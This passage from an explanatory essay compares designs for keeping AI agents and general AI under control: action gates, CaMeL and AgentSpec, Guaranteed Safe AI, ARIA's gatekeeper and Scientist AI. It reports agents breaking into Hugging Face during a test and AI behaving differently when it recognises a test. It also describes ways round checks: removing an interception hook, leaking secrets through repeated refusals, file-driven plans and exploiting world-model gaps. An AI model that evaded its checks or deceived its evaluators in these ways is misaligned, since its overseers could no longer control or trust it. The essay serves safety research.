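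An agent can restore an edited file from a copy, but it can't recall an email that someone has read. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks each step of a plan as reversible or irreversible before it runs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that agents in safety-critical settings control equipment only through reversible actions with capped values. A company can make some actions reversible for a time by delaying them, such as by holding outgoing payments until the evening so that it can cancel any of them during the day. The delay leaves time to stop a mistaken payment, just as a self-driving car's following distance leaves room to brake.

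Retries give a checker more chances to make a mistake, and they can also repeat actions that have already taken effect. If a plan pays an invoice, fails at the next step and restarts, it may pay twice. Randori avoids this by testing its plan on a simulated account until the plan works, before running it on the real one.

Repeated refusals can also reveal secrets. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL restarts a failed plan from outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks the flow of information. A policy may block an attempt depending on secret data, such as whether a bank balance exceeds some amount. If each attempt reveals whether the balance exceeds a chosen amount, twenty attempts are enough to find a balance of up to about €1 million to the nearest euro.

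### Agents that can reach their own restraints

A car's planner outputs paths, which can't change the brake controller's code. An agent that writes and runs programs has far more ways to affect the software around it. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July.

An agent can get past a checker without attacking it. Garby and colleagues found an example when they ran CaMeL with its policies off. Asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The model had followed CaMeL's design, but its plan gave control of the agent to whoever controlled the file.

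A checker that reads programs can also miss a harmful one. AgentSpec's rules for the programming agent check for signs such as a command that deletes files or a web address that isn't on an approved list. A program can delete a file in many ways, and a capable model may use one that the rule doesn't detect. AgentSpec works by intercepting a function inside the agent's own software framework, so the agent's programs could remove the interception if they had permission to change that framework.

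The gate should therefore run where the agent can't change it, and it should hold the only copy of the bank password, in keeping with the no-bypass rule. An agent with an administrator's password could reprogram its gate, as the Triton attackers did with a plant's safety controllers. The gate also has to get its evidence directly. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) proposes that agents only suggest changes to the official record of a task, and that separate software commit them based on admissible evidence. Under such a rule, the gate would check the approval system itself before allowing payment of an invoice, rather than rely on the agent's report that a manager had approved it.

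Even a well-placed gate can contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could lose track of a value's source. If a plan inserted the invoice's account number into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that secret data can't influence its public outputs, except through whether a program finishes. The proof assumes that developers label every data source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. It also covers only what happens inside the interpreter, so it doesn't apply if an agent breaks into the computer running the interpreter.

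## General AI: proposals to separate goals, prediction and checking

A gate in front of a software agent works because people can list the agent's tools and write rules for them. A general AI, able to do most intellectual work, might design a drug and then plan a city's bus routes. Nobody could write rules in advance for everything it might do. Four proposals would divide such an AI in other ways.

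### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which general intelligence comes from many systems that each perform tasks. It is an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service could be far better than any human and know a great deal about history and science, but its job would end with the text, whereas an agent told to make a company grow would have no such end point.

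Drexler's proposal gives different tasks to separate AI services. People set the goals by choosing which services to use and how to combine them. To show that the combined system is safe, engineers would have to establish that each service stays within its limits and that the combination doesn't act like an open-ended agent.

The second condition is harder to establish. Suppose one service forecasts a shop's sales, another recommends prices and a third changes them, and each takes a second to run. If somebody connects them in a loop and leaves it running, the loop will keep adjusting prices to increase revenue indefinitely, although each service is bounded. A time limit on each service won't prevent this, so the loop itself needs a limit or a person who has to renew it.

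*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model for each task. If many services share one foundation model, they may all misread a document in the same way, which is a common-cause failure. Drexler later extended the framework to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, but using the same model in many services still weakens the separation.

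### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for checking an AI, however it was built and whether or not anyone understands its inner workings. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

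The proposal separates the AI that finds a solution from the standard for judging it. Society should ideally set that standard through collective deliberation, while users give the AI their own task. The model must include every relevant effect, the specification must capture what people mean by "safe", and the proof must be valid. A proof-checker can establish only that the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They also warn that an AI might recognise a test and behave differently during it, so good test results could be misleading.

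"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verification methods from 0 to 10. Automated tests that would eventually cover every input reach only level 7, because full coverage could take unlimited time. At level 8, engineers can stop the tests and know how much they have left uncovered. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

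The paper applies the scheme to a self-driving car. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for the backup system. Monitors check whether the road still matches the assumptions in the world model, and if it doesn't, the backup takes over.

### Balancing a power grid

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) gives an example outside driving. Grid operators keep reserve power stations running at partial output because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. An AI that managed the reserves and batteries more precisely could waste less renewable energy. Its specification might require that voltage never fall below a certain level and that the grid always have a certain number of minutes of backup power.

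In an example with invented numbers, the AI proposes switching off a gas plant for half an hour, which would leave 1,900 megawatts in reserve. According to the world model, demand could be 300 megawatts above forecast, wind power could be 500 megawatts below forecast, and any one power station, supplying up to 1,000 megawatts, could fail. If all three happened together, the grid would need 1,800 megawatts of reserve, so the proposal passes. But if batteries supply 600 megawatts of the reserve, they need 300 megawatt-hours of charge to last the half-hour. With only 200 megawatt-hours, they would run out after 20 minutes, so the verifier should reject the proposal.

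Like a car's following distance, the reserve allows for the worst behaviour the model permits. The check doesn't depend on why the AI proposes switching off the plant.

A car's checker examines each path just before the car takes it, whereas in Dalrymple's scheme the AI has to prove that a finished controller will keep the grid within its limits in every condition the model covers. A separate proof-checker confirms the proof before anyone installs the controller. After that, monitors check for signs that the real grid no longer matches the model.

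The fallback is also different, because a power grid can't stop safely the way a car can by pulling over. Preventing a wider blackout may require cutting power to some districts, and somebody has to decide beforehand which ones.

The world model can also omit a danger. If two power stations run the same faulty software and fail together, the grid could need 2,800 megawatts. There would be a blackout even though the proof was valid. False sensor readings could cause a similar problem, and approval from several AI systems adds little protection if they all rely on the same readings. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) proposes "evidence-independent" safety gates for AI agents in electricity distribution.

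### ARIA's gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called the combination of world model, specification and proof-checking a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write the model and specification, and people would review every change. Another AI would search for proofs, and a small, verified program would check them. Groups of stakeholders would decide what risks were acceptable. The final proof would have to show that the chance of an unsafe outcome stayed below a set limit for every starting condition in the model.

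The plan also allowed for checks during operation and cited Black-Box Simplex, in which a vehicle always keeps a tested escape plan. By the end of the programme, ARIA hoped to show an AI outperforming existing operations in at least one area, such as grid balancing.

ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million strand to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably gain many of those capabilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress disproved this.

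Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme will end in late 2027. Its thesis still mentions certified combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but the first projects mostly protect systems from attack rather than control a powerful AI.

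One earlier ARIA-funded project studied the grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026. The first is a method for coordinating large numbers of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries within the network's limits. The second shows that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use. Both are advances in control, but neither provides a gatekeeper for a working grid.

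Progress on software proofs has been faster. Ammann (2026) notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib and prove that decompressing a file always restores the original.

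Compression suits this method unusually well because "restores the original" is a short and nearly complete definition of success. Making proofs easier to produce helps less when nobody can write such a definition.

### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI separates predicting the world from choosing what to do in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it to help scientists, support research on safer AI, and check AI agents' proposed actions. The organisation LawZero is developing it from research led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

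LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people makes them "care" about the effects of their answers, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, is trained only to model the world accurately, not to act or hold a conversation.

When Scientist AI acts as a guardrail, the user gives the agent its goal. The Predictor estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is too high. People have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to allow. LawZero would need to show that training doesn't give the Predictor hidden goals, that its estimates are accurate even for unusual actions, and that the agent can't bypass the guardrail.

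On the power grid, the Predictor might estimate that disconnecting a certain line has a one-in-500 chance of causing a blackout. If the limit is one in 100,000, the guardrail blocks the action, without anyone having to write a formal model of the grid. But small risks add up over an agent's many actions, just as they do over a car's many decisions, so the guardrail also needs a limit on total risk.

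LawZero argues in a published formal safety case that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes deception very unlikely. This argument addresses the risk that the Predictor conceals information, but not the risk that it makes unintentional errors.

The system is still in development. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing resources to train and test the system's main components. Canada and Germany have also committed up to $300 million to LawZero. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The case for Scientist AI therefore rests mainly on theory, because a working guardrail does not yet have a performance record like that of a car's emergency brake.

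### Harm has no distance formula

Mobileye can express a safe following distance in metres, but no comparable formula exists for harm to people. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gives an example of what one might look like. It requires the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing to be below one in 10,000.

This leaves "harmed" undefined, and "nothing" is also hard to define. If a power grid's controller did nothing, the grid might soon black out, so even a bad AI would look good in comparison. Engineers could instead compare the AI with the existing control system, but that is a different standard.

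The formula also treats moving harm from one group to another as a new harm. Suppose a failure is about to cut power to 100,000 homes in the north, and the AI can prevent this by cutting power to 1,000 in the south. If losing power counts as harm, cutting off the southern homes would break the rule, because they would otherwise have kept their power. Some people would want that rule and others would want the AI to protect the larger number of homes, and mathematics can't settle which is right.

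Engineers can use simpler measures in place of harm, but a capable AI may satisfy a measure and still cause harm. It could, for example, keep voltage within limits by disconnecting customers. The specification would then need a rule about disconnections, and perhaps another about hospitals.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. AI could also suggest rules and find cases where two versions conflict. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, though this doesn't make the statement any easier to write.

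### Models of people and living things

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove what will happen. Even with such rules, it would be hard to give software accurate enough data about the world's starting conditions. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

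A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar case about biology. The speaker says that some proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow for everything people might do instead of predicting what each person will do, much as Mobileye's formula allows for the car in front braking at any strength up to a limit. But the more behaviour the model allows for, the less the AI can do. If the grid model allowed for demand doubling at any moment, almost every plan would fail.

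They also show how small errors in the model weaken a guarantee over time. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year has 17,520 half-hours. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee holds for the whole year with at least 98 per cent probability. If ε is one in 10,000, that minimum falls to 17 per cent. Engineers can estimate ε for a car from braking tests, but nobody has a comparable way to test a model of how a society will respond to a new AI.

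Another reply is that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could succeed by trying something, watching the result and adjusting, without predicting the whole course of events. Even if it had an accurate model, people might not be able to read it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, as a vision for future systems, training AI to build models that engineers can formally analyse and that the AI corrects as it learns.

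Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries and much more mathematically capable AI within a decade, so the slow adoption of formal methods so far may not predict their future use. The recent software proofs support his view on how much work proofs take, but they don't resolve Dickson's objection about the physical world.

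Omohundro also wants makers of self-driving cars to provide machine-checkable safety certificates at several levels, covering society as well as the vehicle. One of his examples is an attacker who takes control of many cars to block roads, which a certificate for a single car's braking wouldn't cover.

The disagreement is smaller for narrow guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the guarantee requires no model of the human body. But the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

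### When the AI is more capable than its checker

A more capable AI may find a dangerous action that its checker can't recognise as dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof-checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, and an AI can't make an invalid proof valid, however capable it is.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) states that this argument requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts anything that breaks the specification. As with Simplex, the guarantee then holds however unreliable the AI is. A sound verifier may still reject good work, which reduces efficiency but not safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the result in its title, so some of this inefficiency is unavoidable.

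However, a capable AI can also exploit mistakes in the world model. Suppose the grid model omits the fact that a certain transformer overheats after three hours at full load. A weak optimiser might never run it that hard, but a stronger one would discover that doing so saves money. Its proof would pass because the model shows no risk, even though the plan would make the real transformer fail.

People therefore have to examine the model at least as thoroughly as the AI does. In Dalrymple's original plan, AI systems of roughly human ability would have helped write the models, while the controller could be much more capable. Limiting the assistants makes them less dangerous, but weaker systems would then help describe the world in which a stronger one operates. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proof work, and is funding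 tools to help people inspect those specifications and assumptions.

LawZero holds that an AI can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens in it. If so, developers could make the Predictor as capable as the agents it checks without making it dangerous. But the Predictor would have to keep pace with those agents, whose developers may have far more computing power.

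### Following every rule for a bad purpose

An AI could keep the grid within all its limits and still favour one company's power stations, raising everyone's bills. A rule on prices might stop this, but only if someone thought to include it.

None of the four proposals can guarantee a good goal. In Drexler's model, people can commission a harmful service. A guardrail built on the Predictor blocks only what people have defined as harm. A verifier confirms that an AI meets its specification, regardless of who wrote the specification. Dalrymple warned in the 2024 thesis that a method for making AI follow arbitrary specifications could fail to account for people the AI affects, and that the planned machine-learning work could also make misuse easier.

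The proposed remedy was for affected groups to help set the specification and decide whether to deploy the AI. ARIA still funds research on how to combine people's preferences fairly. Writing the specification down also lets outsiders challenge it, as they can with Mobileye's braking values.

### Competition from unified agents

Tesla argues for training one driving network on the grounds that information gets lost between separate parts. A similar argument favours a single general agent, since a business owner may find it easier to give one AI a revenue target than to choose and supervise dozens of services. The FAR.AI speaker predicts that using only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

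Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the effort comes at the start. Once engineers have a good specification and world model for a power grid, they can use both to check many controllers. This works best where the environment changes slowly.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also estimates how competitive safe AI would need to be. In its simplified model, AI developers might agree to use only systems with safety guarantees if those systems provided more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI, and if the restrictions made it safe to release more powerful AI within 15 years. The 5 per cent figure is low because Dalrymple assumes developers would give up a lot of profit to avoid a catastrophe. ARIA's later doubts about international agreement are evidence against relying on such an agreement.

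Governments could instead require guarantees. Max Tegmark, another co-author, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that general AI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, much like drugs sold without evidence of their safety. Companies would then have no advantage in skipping the proof, at least in countries that enforced the law. Scientist AI would be easier to adopt because companies could add it to agents they already use. They would lose only the actions it blocked and the time spent on checking.

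### Cummings's lessons from self-driving cars

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who had recently worked for the US highway safety agency, argued in 2023 that self-driving cars reveal wider problems with AI. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* opens with a count of at least 25 US deaths linked to automotive AI, including driver assistance. In *Deploying AI*, Cummings lists five lessons: human errors in coding replace human errors in operation; AI can fail in surprising ways; estimating probabilities is not the same as exercising judgement under uncertainty; maintaining AI matters as much as creating it; and developers need to consider AI's effects on the whole system.

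The third lesson directly challenges Scientist AI, which relies on probability estimates, because a network may give a confident answer about a scene unlike anything in its training data, where a person would slow down and look again. Guaranteed Safe AI tries to handle this by also allowing for possibilities that nobody can assign a probability to. LawZero would need to show that its Predictor can detect when a situation is unlike its training data.

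Waymo's later crash record is the best evidence against the pessimistic reading of the first lesson, because it suggests that coding mistakes can cause less harm than the driving mistakes they replace. But the school-bus violations that followed one of Waymo's software releases support the lesson about maintenance.

The power cut that stranded Waymo's cars supports the lesson about whole systems. Cummings has since extended the argument to all safety-critical uses of AI in a talk described in PSW Science's *The 2,486th Meeting of the Society*. For a power grid, the lesson about maintenance means engineers would have to update the world model whenever new batteries, power stations or habits changed how the grid behaved, then prove again that the controller was safe.
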